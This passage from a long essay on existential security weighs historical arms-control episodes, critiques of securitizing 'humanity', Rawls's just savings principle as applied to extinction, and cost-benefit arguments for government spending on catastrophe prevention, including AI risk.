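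He presents this as what it might take to survive one kind of black ball, rather than as a policy for the present, and he acknowledges that the same tools could help a despotic world regime. The argument therefore depends on such a black ball existing, and nobody knows whether one does. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call the paper the most dramatic sign so far of where an uncritical embrace of security thinking may lead. The system would have to be running before anyone drew the black ball, so people would have to live under it because of a danger that might not exist.

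Later generations would get the best protection anyone can design, but they would have to wear the surveillance device from birth. If Bostrom's condition is false, they will have inherited worldwide surveillance they don't need, and it may be too entrenched for them to remove.

### Atomic control, 1942–1946

Governments have twice come close to treating a weapon as a danger to all humanity. In his doctoral dissertation, Sears studied both episodes, and artificial intelligence since 2014, to find out why states so often fail to act on such dangers.

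In its first resolution, in January 1946, the United Nations General Assembly created a commission on atomic energy and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons. An American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had a plan by March. Its members doubted that inspectors could police national programmes, because much of the work needed for a power station is also needed for a bomb. They proposed that an international authority own or manage all the dangerous stages, from uranium mining onwards. Finding a state doing any of this work itself would then be enough to show that it had broken the rules.

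Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the commission on 14 June, telling delegates they had to choose between "the quick and the dead". He had added punishments for states that broke the rules, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the veto would stay.

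Each plan's order of steps left one side exposed. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to outsiders while the United States was still the only country with the bomb. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anybody could check what the Soviet Union was building. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

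Sears calls an attempt like this macrosecuritization, meaning securitization on behalf of something much larger than a state. No world body has the authority to declare an emergency for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. According to his theory, their leaders are presented with two rival accounts of the danger, one in which a weapon threatens humanity and another in which a rival threatens the nation. Leaders tend to accept the national account when the balance of power is unstable, when the people who promote it have more influence at home, and when they are already inclined to see the rival as the greater threat. Sears concludes that macrosecuritization fails when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the existential threat.

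The events of 1946 fit this well. The American nuclear monopoly was bound to end and nobody knew when, which made the balance of power very unstable. Scientists such as Niels Bohr had pressed for international control since 1944, but they had far less influence than the soldiers and diplomats who distrusted Moscow. Stalin was also unlikely to believe that an American plan to inspect Soviet factories was meant to benefit humanity.

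*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, a study of the same negotiations and of climate diplomacy between 1987 and 1992, gives a different explanation. People who work within a system of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" a global danger, or come to see it as something humanity can live with indefinitely, because taking it at face value would mean transforming the system. If Sears is right, nuclear weapons should become negotiable when rivals stop fearing each other. If leaders have instead grown used to the bomb, better relations will not be enough. The years after the Cold War offer a rough test. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 today, so rivalry clearly matters. Yet none of the five original nuclear powers gave up its arsenal, even in the 1990s, when their relations were as good as they have ever been.

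### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1968–1972

Negotiations over biological weapons went better, at least on paper. In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating over them separately from chemical weapons, which were harder to give up because armies had used them and might want to again. In November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons. One reason he gave was that they could start global epidemics and "impair the health of future generations". The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, and in its preamble the parties say they act "for the sake of all mankind".

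The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another may complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed bad meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Governments then spent more than six years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

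On Sears's theory, the great powers could agree to ban germ weapons in 1972 because they feared each other less. Relations were improving and neither side had a monopoly to protect. A simpler explanation is that germ weapons were slow and unpredictable, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads hardly needed them. The United States gave up something its own advisers thought it could do without. If fear for humanity had been driving the talks, the parties would probably have insisted on a way to verify compliance. Two cases are too few to settle which explanation is right, but they suggest that states will promise to protect humanity when they give up little by doing so. They also suggest that without inspections, even if some governments promise sincerely, people remain at risk from those that break the promise.

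### Why nuclear states keep their weapons

Lewis-Jones starts from the present nuclear danger. He cites a recent war game in which teams played out a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan fifteen times. Three games ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. This shows that people trying to win a limited war can escalate it into an unlimited one. It doesn't measure how likely such a war is, because the organisers chose the scenario and the players knew that nobody would really die. Lewis-Jones argues that states which run this risk cannot be acting for the sake of survival, since nuclear war threatens the state as well as the species.

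His explanation is that they want what scholars of international relations call ontological security, a stable sense of who they are. States get this from routines, even dangerous ones. American officials drew a sense of national purpose from decades of deterring Moscow, and NATO says it will remain a nuclear alliance for as long as nuclear weapons exist. Disarming would mean giving up part of that identity. Lewis-Jones thinks liberal states could be persuaded that threatening to kill millions of civilians conflicts with their other principles. He wants the great powers to move to "common security", in which they seek safety with their adversaries instead of against them.

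The claim that survival cannot be the motive goes too far. In the example of the two rivals, a government that cared only about its own survival, with no psychological attachment to its bombs, would still keep them if it thought the chance of being cheated was above one in ten. Identity may explain more where the military reasons are weaker, as in the 1990s, when Britain and France kept their weapons though hardly anyone was threatening to invade them.

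He also differs from those who want existential security to replace national security. States will adopt it, he says, only if they can present it as in their national interest. That is sensible advice, and arms control has mostly worked this way. Two governments that each want to survive can agree on inspectors, because inspectors lower the chance of being cheated. In the example, once that chance falls below one in ten, disarmament becomes the selfish choice as well. But a policy that depends on national interest will protect later generations only from dangers that the nation also fears for itself.

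### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry are sympathetic to Sears and credit him as the first in his field to define "security". They object to what happens when someone puts the idea into practice.

They begin with the word "humanity". They point out that although it seems to include everyone, people who claimed to act for humanity or civilisation have often decided that some others were savages and did not count. The word also hides differences between the people it does include. A farmer in Bangladesh and an oil executive in Houston belong to the same threatened species, but the executive did far more to produce the threat and the farmer is far more exposed to it. *Endgame Philosophy* reports a related complaint from the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who argues that treating the present danger as wholly unprecedented ignores past genocides and undervalues what the peoples who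 lived through them know about survival.

Sears's defenders could reply that they need only a thin idea of humanity. Everyone with a human body can die in a plague, and a policy against plagues does not have to settle whose culture is civilised. This reply works if the goal is survival alone, but it fails if the goal also includes preserving advanced civilisation. Lewis-Jones writes that existential security "dismisses the value of human futures" in which advanced civilisation has collapsed. On that version, a policy meant to protect future generations would give no weight to the lives of a few million people herding goats after a nuclear winter. The defenders would do better to drop the requirement that civilisation be advanced.

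Another objection is that a policy that treats risks as threats, as Bostrom's panopticon does, has no natural place to stop. A threat is direct and close, like an army massing at the border, and the emergency can end when it passes, whereas a risk is a condition that might lead to harm someday, and such conditions are everywhere. Governments could keep exceptional measures for threats and manage risks by ordinary law, as they do with dams and aircraft. But with extinction, a government that waits until the danger is close may have waited too long. It would have to act early, on weak evidence, and by ordinary means that a later parliament can reverse. That is harder than declaring an emergency, though the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows that governments can ban a whole class of weapons without one.

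Hobson and Corry worry most about power. Sears assumed that the logic of security stays the same when its object is humanity rather than a state. Hobson and Corry reply that this logic developed with national security after the Second World War and encourages dividing the world into friends and enemies. If strong states apply it to the whole planet, "humanity" may come to mean whatever those states want. The Nation's *What Will the State Look Like in an Era of Ecological Disaster?* describes a similar forecast in the book *Climate Leviathan*, in which a planetary sovereign declares an emergency and takes command of a capitalist world "all in the name of saving life".

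Hobbes's account of representation implies that nobody can yet act in humanity's name, because humanity has no single representative, and that the first body strong enough to do so would also decide what humanity wanted. Craig and Ploof would see this as the solution, while Hobson and Corry see it as the danger.

Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, responds to the charge that calling climate change a security issue encourages secrecy and the suspension of rights by suggesting it be presented as a matter of global rather than national security. Hobson and Corry would not be satisfied with this reply, since they doubt that the habits of national security disappear when the scale changes. Deudney's arms control is a better answer, because it limits the strongest states instead of giving them new powers. A government that claims to defend humanity can show it is sincere by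 letting foreign inspectors into its own laboratories and missile bases. The Soviet Union refused such inspections in 1946, and the United States rejected the draft inspection system for biological weapons in 2001.

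## The Rawlsian case: what each generation owes the next

On Hobbes's account, a state has reason to protect people born in 2300 only where its present subjects also gain, because people not yet born have nothing to bargain with. Rawls instead imagined an agreement in which bargaining power makes no difference, because nobody taking part knows how much they have.

### Choosing without knowing when you live

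In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) calls this imagined agreement the original position. The parties choose principles for their society without knowing whether they are rich or poor, talented or not, devout or not. A person who may turn out to be a cleaner will be wary of a rule that favours landlords. Rawls thinks the parties would put equal basic liberties first. After that, they would want fair access to jobs and offices, and they would allow income inequalities only if these benefit the worst off as much as possible. He calls this last requirement the difference principle.

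The parties also don't know which generation they belong to or how technologically advanced their society is, but they know that they are contemporaries. Rawls rejected an assembly of everyone who will ever live because he thought it would "stretch fantasy too far". The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in his talk *The good news about just saving*, gives a more precise reason. How much a society saves affects who is born, so some members of such an assembly would owe their existence to how it voted.

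Contemporaries who each want as much as possible for themselves have no reason to save anything. "Either earlier generations have saved or they have not," Rawls writes, and nothing the contemporaries decide can change that. The difference principle doesn't justify saving either, because later people can do nothing for the poorest members of the first generation, and saving would make those people poorer still.

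In 1971 Rawls got round this by assuming that the parties care about their descendants. Each party stands for a family line. He imagines himself as a father, asks how much he would put aside for his son, and compares that with what he would feel entitled to expect from his own father. The amounts that seem fair from both sides, one for each level of wealth a society might reach, make up the just savings principle.

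The philosopher Jane English objected in 1976 that this builds the conclusion into the premises. The parties save because Rawls has made them want to. She pointed out that he did not need this assumption, because he already assumes that everyone will comply with whatever principles the parties choose. If "everyone" includes earlier generations, a party who chooses to save can expect her ancestors to have saved for her. Hubin (1976) made the same point independently in *Justice and Future Generations*. He added that if the parties may care about their families, it is hard to say why they may not also care about their friends, or why their concern should stop at grandchildren.

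Rawls came to agree that his solution was defective. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), quoted in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (Picchio 2024), the parties have no special feeling for their descendants. Instead, they may choose a savings principle only if they "must want all previous generations to have followed it". A party who would like to save nothing must accept that her ancestors saved nothing either, and so imagine herself living in a hut.

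Taken literally, this later rule could make every history count as just. A woman asked what she wants her ancestors to have done might answer "exactly what they did", since otherwise she would never have been born. Mogensen replies that she already knows she exists, so she can leave her own existence out of the decision. That seems right for questions about saving, but assuming that she exists causes a problem when the danger is extinction.

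### How much to save, and when to stop

Rawls thought that nobody could work out exact savings rates, but he described how saving should change as a society grows richer. A poor society should save little, because saving hurts more when people have little to spare, and a richer one should save more. Once just institutions are secure, net saving can fall to zero, and each generation's duty is then to maintain those institutions and the material base they need. Each generation hands on knowledge, culture and skills as well as machines and factories. Rawls did not expect people at this stage to be especially rich, and he suspected that much more wealth would only distract them.

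Rawls wanted to avoid the huge sacrifices that Ramsey's approach tends to demand. Mogensen cites a model by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which the best policy sets aside at least two thirds of what a society produces. Discounting the future could lower that figure, but Rawls rejects it as unjust. If we count the people of 2100 for less because they are far from us in time, they could count us for less for the same reason, and people who don't know when they live have no reason to prefer either point of view. Rawls instead limits the sacrifice by setting a goal. Each generation owes its fair share of what it takes to reach and keep a just society, and nobody can demand more, however much later people would benefit.

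The first generations to save still fare worst. Kant found it disconcerting that early generations should labour on a building that only the last would live in. Rawls replies that this happens because time runs in one direction, which is not in itself unjust. He also has the poorest group in each generation set the savings rate, so that the rich do not decide how much the poor give up. Wall objects in *Just Savings and the Difference Principle* that the reasons that justify saving also count against the difference principle and favour something less egalitarian.

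Picchio uses invented numbers to show how the parties might reason. If nobody saves, every generation has a standard of living of 2. If generations save as Rawls proposes, the first to save has 1, the next has 3, and everyone after that has 5. Parties who wanted to make the worst outcome as good as possible would refuse to save, because 1 is less than 2. Picchio thinks they should instead try to make the best outcome as good as possible, since they cannot estimate the odds, they have a lot to gain, and living at 1 would be bearable. But then they should not stop at 5, and would prefer a principle that keeps the economy growing, which Rawls hoped to avoid.

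Mogensen sees a similar danger in Rawls's later rule. If you ask people how much they want their ancestors to have saved, they may well name a very high figure, because their ancestors did the saving. He proposes that the parties choose the principle they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen. Because everyone complies with that principle, a party's choice is evidence of how much her ancestors saved, although it doesn't change what they did. If she chooses a low rate, she learns the unwelcome fact that they saved little for her. If she chooses a high rate, she learns that she inherited more but must also give up more, so she has to weigh the larger inheritance against the larger sacrifice. Mogensen doesn't work out what rate she would choose, and he leaves open whether justice requires something modest, as Rawls believed, or something closer to Arrow's two thirds.

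Rawls writes that all generations are "virtually represented" in the original position. This is much weaker than the representation a child gets from a court-appointed lawyer. A finance minister can adopt this point of view by asking what savings policy she would want if she did not know when she lived. She may then treat the people of 2300 fairly, but they have not authorised her to act for them, and she has no more power than before. Rawls denies that a democratic government may overrule its voters about how much to save, because he thinks a government with that power would usually commit greater injustices. But he accepts that voters can seriously wrong later generations by causing irreversible damage. In such cases he allows citizens to use civil disobedience, and even allows an official to try to get round the public's decision.

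### From saving to survival

Rawls was thinking about investment and seems to have expected things to keep improving. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons extend his principle to catastrophe. If each generation must preserve a just society for the next, it must also avoid wiping out the people who would live in it, or leaving them under a tyranny they can never escape. They add that no generation would want its predecessors to have negligently exposed it to a large risk.

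Rawls's later test works well for many dangers. Suppose people in 2076 discover that a laboratory their grandparents built has been leaking dangerous viruses for years. They would want their grandparents to have followed stricter safety rules, even if those cost more. By the test, the stricter rules are the just ones, and the living owe the same care to people in the next century. A society that has stopped accumulating wealth would still have to pay for this care, just as a town that has finished its sea wall still has to pay for repairs.

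Porter and Gibbons also draw on an often overlooked remark in Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) that a principle requiring society to meet people's basic needs may come before even the equal liberties, at least so far as people need things such as food and shelter to use those liberties. A starving person, for example, can make little use of freedom of the press. A worldwide catastrophe would deprive almost everyone of their basic needs at once, so preventing one appears to belong at the top of Rawls's priorities. Porter and Gibbons then question whether justice always requires democracy.

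However, the priority of basic needs doesn't settle how to pay for protection. In the earlier example of the closed hospitals, patients lose basic care for certain, to protect other people's basic needs against a disaster that may never happen. Rawls's remark gives no way to weigh the certain loss against the possible one, so someone who accepts it could oppose the closures and still want the programme.

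The parties also don't need to look far ahead to worry about catastrophe. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, puts the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six. This is a personal estimate based on very thin evidence, but as Porter and Gibbons note, even a much lower figure would alarm anyone who might be alive at the time. Picchio's case for gambling doesn't apply here either, since it assumes that the worst outcome is bearable. Parties who would gamble on economic growth could therefore consistently refuse to risk a plague.

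### Three generations

Extinction is harder for Rawls's theory to handle than other disasters, because the parties know that they exist. Suppose a society will have at most three generations, A, B and C, which are the same size and never overlap. Under a cautious policy, everyone has a standard of living of 10. Under a risky policy, the members of A have 12, but there is a 50 percent chance that a side effect makes all of them sterile. If that happens, they still live comfortably, but nobody comes after them. Otherwise, B and C have 10, as they would under the cautious policy.

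| | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cautious policy | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Risky policy, no side effect | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Risky policy, side effect | 12 | nobody | nobody |

A party behind the veil of ignorance doesn't know whether she belongs to A, B or C. If she belongs to A, the risky policy gives her 2 more. If she belongs to B or C, the side effect cannot have happened, and she still has 10. She should choose the risky policy because it might make her better off and cannot make her worse off. The people who would have filled the two empty cells cannot object to this choice because they are not among the parties behind the veil.

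The policy becomes more attractive as extinction becomes more likely. If the policy has no chance of causing extinction, only a third of the people who ever live have 12, whereas all of them do if extinction is certain. The later rule about earlier generations doesn't change this. If B and C adopt the same policy, everyone who ever lives has 12, and none of them has reason to wish that her ancestors had been more careful, because the extinction they risked did not happen.

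Real disasters usually harm people more than sterility does. Suppose the side effect is instead a plague that kills every member of B at about the age of twenty, leaving each of them with 3. A party must then consider that she might be one of them, and if she is cautious she will reject the policy. Rawls's theory can therefore condemn a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic for what it does to the people it kills.

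It still has trouble accounting for the loss of C. Compare that plague with another that kills nine tenths of B but spares enough people for C to be born and live well. The victims have 3 in both cases. Parties who focus on the worst position they might occupy would sacrifice no more to prevent the plague that ends humanity than to prevent the other. Anyone who shares Sears's concern for humankind would think these parties had missed most of what was at stake.

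### What could be wrong with ending the line

Under the assumption Rawls abandoned, a party who represents a family line has something to lose if the line ends, even painlessly, because she will have no descendants to care about. But wanting your grandchildren to do well if you have any is different from wanting to have grandchildren, and Rawls's talk of ties of sentiment could mean either. It would also be strange if extinction were wrong only because of an assumption that Rawls had to drop for other reasons.

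Mogensen considers a more extreme case, which he credits to the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. The first generation could adopt a principle under which it consumes everything and has no children. If the parties are offered this principle, they can work out that they must be the first generation, because later people could not prevent their own existence by choosing it. They will then choose it, since it gives them the most. Mogensen doubts that the veil of ignorance should hide any option that reveals when the parties live, because the veil is meant to stop people from favouring themselves over others who exist, and if they choose this principle, no one else will exist.

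His own answer again treats a choice as evidence. A party who picks Gustafsson's principle learns that hers is the only generation, and a poor one. If she picks a principle that requires saving, she learns that there are many generations, most of them richer, and that she may well belong to one of those. She would rather learn the latter. However, this preference depends on later people being better off. In the three-generation example, B and C are poorer than A is under the risky policy, so a party who learns that the line ended learns something good about her own standard of living. The same would hold in Rawls's mature society, where net saving has stopped. A generation there that used up its capital and had no children could live better than any that preserved it.

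Picchio would not let the parties consider that they might be the last generation. Rawls defines a society as a system of cooperation from one generation to the next, so he presumably would not let them consider ending that cooperation after one generation. Picchio grants that if people knew they were the last generation, for instance because a huge asteroid was approaching, Rawls's theory would need radical revision or replacement. Picchio's restriction keeps the theory consistent and may be harmless for ordinary questions about saving. But governments that build nuclear arsenals run some risk of making a generation the last, and the theory offers them no guidance on that risk if the parties cannot consider it.

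Porter and Gibbons derive the duty from the nature of social cooperation over time, so it doesn't depend on the claims of particular future people. In their view, a generation that passes on an ever greater chance of catastrophe violates the spirit of that cooperation, whoever its successors turn out to be. On related problems, they refer readers to Jeffrey Reiman's 2007 paper on the non-identity problem in the original position and Anja Karnein's 2022 paper on whether cooperation across time is possible.

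Ending a cooperative scheme does not obviously violate it. Business partners can agree to close their firm without wronging one another, and a duty to keep a school safe for its pupils does not require anyone to ensure that it has pupils. Rawls's duty to preserve just institutions may likewise apply only while there are people to live under them.

A better defence appeals to Rawls's claim that the living can wrong their predecessors as well as their descendants. Suppose four generations have worked on Kant's building so that later people could live there. If the fifth burns it for firewood and has no children, it betrays the first four, even though there is no sixth generation to harm. On this view extinction has victims of a sort, but they are dead, and many people doubt that the dead can be wronged or think that their wishes count for less than the comfort of the living. The duty to past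 generations also would not apply to the first generation, which inherited nothing. On its own, this duty seems too weak to justify the enormous weight that defenders of existential security place on avoiding extinction.

### Resources, climate and distance

Hubin doubts that duties of justice extend far into the future. Following Hume, Rawls held that questions of justice arise among people who are roughly equal in power, so that none can dominate the rest. Hubin points out that earlier generations can ruin later ones without fear of retaliation. He concludes that we have duties of justice concerning the next generation or two, but that we owe these duties to our contemporaries, who love their children. A party in the original position might turn out to be a parent. If she agreed to a rule that let people spoil the earth, the money she saved would not make up for watching her children live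 with the result. Toward later generations, Hubin thinks we have only a duty of beneficence. The distinction matters for public budgets because a government short of money can postpone acts of beneficence more easily than it can postpone what justice requires.

Forster (2019), in *Rawlsian Justice*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. Rawls also recognised natural duties, such as the duty not to injure people, which bind us without any agreement. Forster argues that these duties matter most when the other person is weak, so the helplessness of future people strengthens their claim on us. Most people reason this way about small children, who cannot retaliate either. Others have tried to keep the idea of fair exchange by adjusting Rawls's model. Attas (2009), in *A Transgenerational Difference Principle*, argues that one can rebuild the original position so that generations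 have a mutual relationship there, though they have none in the real world. Brandstedt (2016), in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, also reinterprets the model to answer the problem of reciprocity.

How far into the future a duty extends matters more for natural resources than for wealth. If every generation leaves its children a little more capital than it received, wealth builds up for centuries even if nobody looks more than thirty years ahead. Hubin observes that oil and soil are different because they have to be conserved. Each generation might leave its children enough for a comfortable life until one generation had nothing left to pass on. Carbon dioxide raises the same problem because it stays in the air for so long.

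Rawls's later rule does better here because the parties must consider all earlier generations. Pontin (2019), in *The Role of 'Previous Generations' in the Just Savings Principle*, applies it to the environment and considers it an improvement on the 1971 version. For climate change, we might apply it by asking what people today would want the Victorians to have done about coal. Few would want them to have left it all in the ground, since coal powered the railways and factories from which later wealth grew. But if the Victorians had understood the damage and had affordable alternatives, we would want them to have switched. We understand the damage and have affordable alternatives for many uses, so by the same test we ought to switch.

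The rule is less help in deciding what may replace a stable climate. A government might propose to keep burning coal and compensate later generations with better hospitals. Rawls's broad idea of capital seems to permit some exchanges of this kind. But better hospitals would not restore a country lost to the sea, and Rawls never says which losses later generations must accept compensation for.

### A world too poor for Rawls

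All of this assumes what Rawls calls moderate scarcity, in which a society has enough for everyone to live decently if it shares things fairly. Mulgan's *Ethics for a Broken World* imagines a future in which the climate is chaotic, each generation is worse off than the last, and bad years leave too little food or water to keep everyone alive. Such a society cannot meet everyone's basic needs first, as Rawls requires, and it needs some way to decide who goes without.

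According to *Justice as Fairness in a Broken World* (Arvan, 2014), Mulgan's answer is a survival lottery. The parties in a "broken" original position know that some people will have to die, so they look for a fair way to choose who. In one version, everyone gets the best ticket that society can guarantee to all. In another, people choose how much risk to take. Cautious people become workers, who live modestly but fairly safely, while gamblers become aristocrats, who live well but are the first to die when the population has to shrink.

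Arvan thinks the parties would refuse to let chance decide who lives. Rawls holds that people should only make agreements they could keep once they know who they are, and an aristocrat chosen by lot to die would probably resist. Some people would also hate to have their survival left to chance, and each party must consider that she may be one of them. Arvan would instead give everyone an equal right to earn food, water and medicine in proportion to how much they contribute to human survival. An engineer who bred a hardier crop would get a larger share than a farmhand who grew it.

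Arvan recognises that a paraplegic might be unable to earn enough to live, but he replies that his scheme improves everyone's chances, including hers, by keeping more people alive. That is hard to accept, since a bigger harvest doesn't help someone who gets none of it, whereas a lottery would give her the same chance as anyone else. She is also at least as likely as Arvan's aristocrat to resist. Arvan's scheme would also make survival depend on talents, which Rawls thought people do not deserve.

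Whichever scheme is fairer, people in a broken world would have good reason to wish that earlier generations had prevented it. Because these people would exist and be hungry, the parties in the original position would have to consider that they might be among them. A state that followed Rawls would therefore have a clearer duty to prevent a lasting collapse than a painless extinction, although Bostrom counts both as existential catastrophes.

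## The case that living people's interests are enough

Rawls's theory has trouble explaining what is wrong with a painless extinction, but a nuclear war or an engineered plague would be painful and would kill many people who are alive today and can vote. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that the danger to living people is reason enough for the American government to spend much more on preventing such disasters, even if future generations do not matter at all. They use cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to decide whether a safety rule for cars or power plants is worth its cost.

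### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for artificial intelligence, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk stays constant. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one of these disasters in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

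They propose a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, a network that tests waterways and wastewater for new germs, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. To decide whether the programme is worth the money, they need a price for a life. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million to save, on average, one of them, so economists say the value of a statistical life is $7 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and $7 million was the bottom of its range.

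| Input or result | Figure |
|---|---:|
| Cost of the programme over ten years | under $400 billion |
| Cut in the chance of a global catastrophe this decade | 0.1 percentage points |
| American population | 330 million |
| An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe | at least 5 in 9 |
| American lives saved, on average | about 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years | $646 billion |
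| Share of that value for Americans already alive | about $517 billion |

The programme passes the test even if only the last row counts. Most of the inputs are cautious, but the cut of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement that nobody can check. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. If the true figure were half that, the benefits would be worth $323 billion and the programme could cost more than it saved. It breaks even if it prevents a catastrophe in about one world in 1,600. Their own best guess is a cut of 0.5 points, which would make the benefits worth $3.2 trillion, or eight times the cost. Someone who thinks Ord's estimates are far too high could reject the whole calculation, because a programme cannot cut a risk by more than the risk's total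 size.

The pandemic measures have better support. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a yearly chance of 1 percent, so the measures would need to prevent only one in five to achieve that reduction. They would cost about $30 billion a year, more than nine tenths of the programme's projected cost. A government could therefore justify most of the spending by citing a kind of disaster that has already happened.

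### What a life is worth when everyone might die

The case depends as much on the dollar value assigned to a life as on the odds of catastrophe. The American judge Richard Posner, who applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes in 2004, used just $50,000 per life for the risk that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet. He thought people would ask for proportionally less compensation as a risk became smaller, and perhaps for none at all if it was tiny enough. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), on the legal fight over such accelerators, replies that a life does not become less valuable because it is less likely to end, and restores the figure to $5 million. Posner's figure would reduce the benefits of Shulman and Thornley's programme to less than $5 billion, but his reasoning hardly applies to a risk reduction of that size. The programme would lower each American's risk of death by about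 1 in 18,000 a year, which is close to the 1 in 10,000 that economists often ask people about.

The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) raises a harder problem in *Existential AI risk*: officials usually apply these values to areas such as car and aircraft safety, where nobody expects everyone to die at once, and the public may not treat the end of humanity as the sum of billions of separate deaths. She compares the theory with US spending on deflecting asteroids. By her rough estimate, about $3 billion has reduced the risk enough to save some 4,000 American lives on average, which implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the benchmark she uses. At that value, Shulman and Thornley's programme would be worth about $65 billion, well below its cost.

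Yet the public seems to want asteroid defence. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work on it. She suggests that people may find very small probabilities hard to judge, so they don't press for more money. Governments also have a reason to wait for each other, since deflecting an asteroid protects even countries that paid nothing. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge this problem. A programme that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill. Counting only living people's interests therefore doesn't make cooperation easy, because each government can still ignore the interests of living foreigners.

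A similar calculation can also justify very large spending. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values an American life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, more than the average American produces in a year. His model gives no weight to future generations, yet under its main assumptions the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for a decade. The figure depends heavily on how well the spending works, and Jones finds that no spending is worthwhile if the risk is low and there is no effective way to reduce it. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find that a benevolent planner would give up 70 percent or more of each year's consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost only about a seventh of 1 percent of national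 income a year, partly because they chose modest measures. Self-interest could justify painful sacrifices if the danger were large enough and money could remove it.

### The sacrifices longtermism could demand

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Its best-known argument for preventing extinction is based on how many people might live in the future. Suppose that 100 trillion more people will live if humanity survives, that their lives will be good, and that a world with more good lives is better. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth 100 million lives on average. Almost any loss to people alive today looks small by comparison.

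Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify too much for a government to rely on it. A state that followed it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies. It might build isolated colonies, underground or in remote places, where residents would train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. It might also be so cautious about new technologies that sick people missed out on cures.

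Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable. They mainly mean this as a prediction that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it, because most citizens would withdraw their support. They add that there are clear moral objections to imposing such a policy, and that longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences. They also see a tactical reason to do so, since voters who suspect that longtermists in power would sacrifice them may shut longtermists out altogether, which would leave both present and future people less safe. They therefore ask longtermists to commit to cost-benefit analysis in politics, in private as well as in public, and to stick to it even after governments have funded everything that passes the test.

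Proponents argue that longtermists would give up little by relying on living people's interests, because the best ways to prevent extinction also save many living people, and because each further measure achieves less than the one before. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered germ escapes and infects a thousand people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak then destroys humanity's prospects, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research that halves the chance of an escape would cut the total to 0.5 percent. Adding a detection network that halves the chance of disaster after an escape would then remove only another 0.25 percentage points, though it would have removed 0.5 on its own.

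The example shows how returns can diminish, but not how much risk would remain after a government had funded everything that passes the test. A longtermist could also reply that even a small remaining risk matters enormously if the future is as large as she believes. With 100 trillion people at stake, eliminating the last 0.25 percentage points of risk would save 250 billion lives in expectation. She could accept the compromise only because she respects other voters or expects to lose without their support.

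### What the living would not pay for

Discounting has much less effect over a ten-year programme than over a century. At 7 percent a year, $100 invested now grows to about $197 in ten years, so a benefit worth $197 in ten years counts as $100 today. This is why $1.27 trillion becomes $646 billion in the calculation. Over longer periods, the same rate gives future deaths very little weight. One death now counts as much as 29 deaths fifty years from now, or nearly 870 deaths a century from now. At 3 percent, it counts as much as 19 deaths a century from now.

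Officials justify discounting by the return money could earn elsewhere and by people's preference for having good things sooner. Both reasons make sense when the same people pay and benefit, but they are much weaker across centuries. Money set aside in 2026 helps people in 2226 only if every government in between leaves it alone, and it cannot compensate anyone the disaster kills. A taxpayer's impatience about her own pleasures also doesn't show that another person's death matters less because it comes later. Rawls rejected discounting based on impatience for a similar reason.

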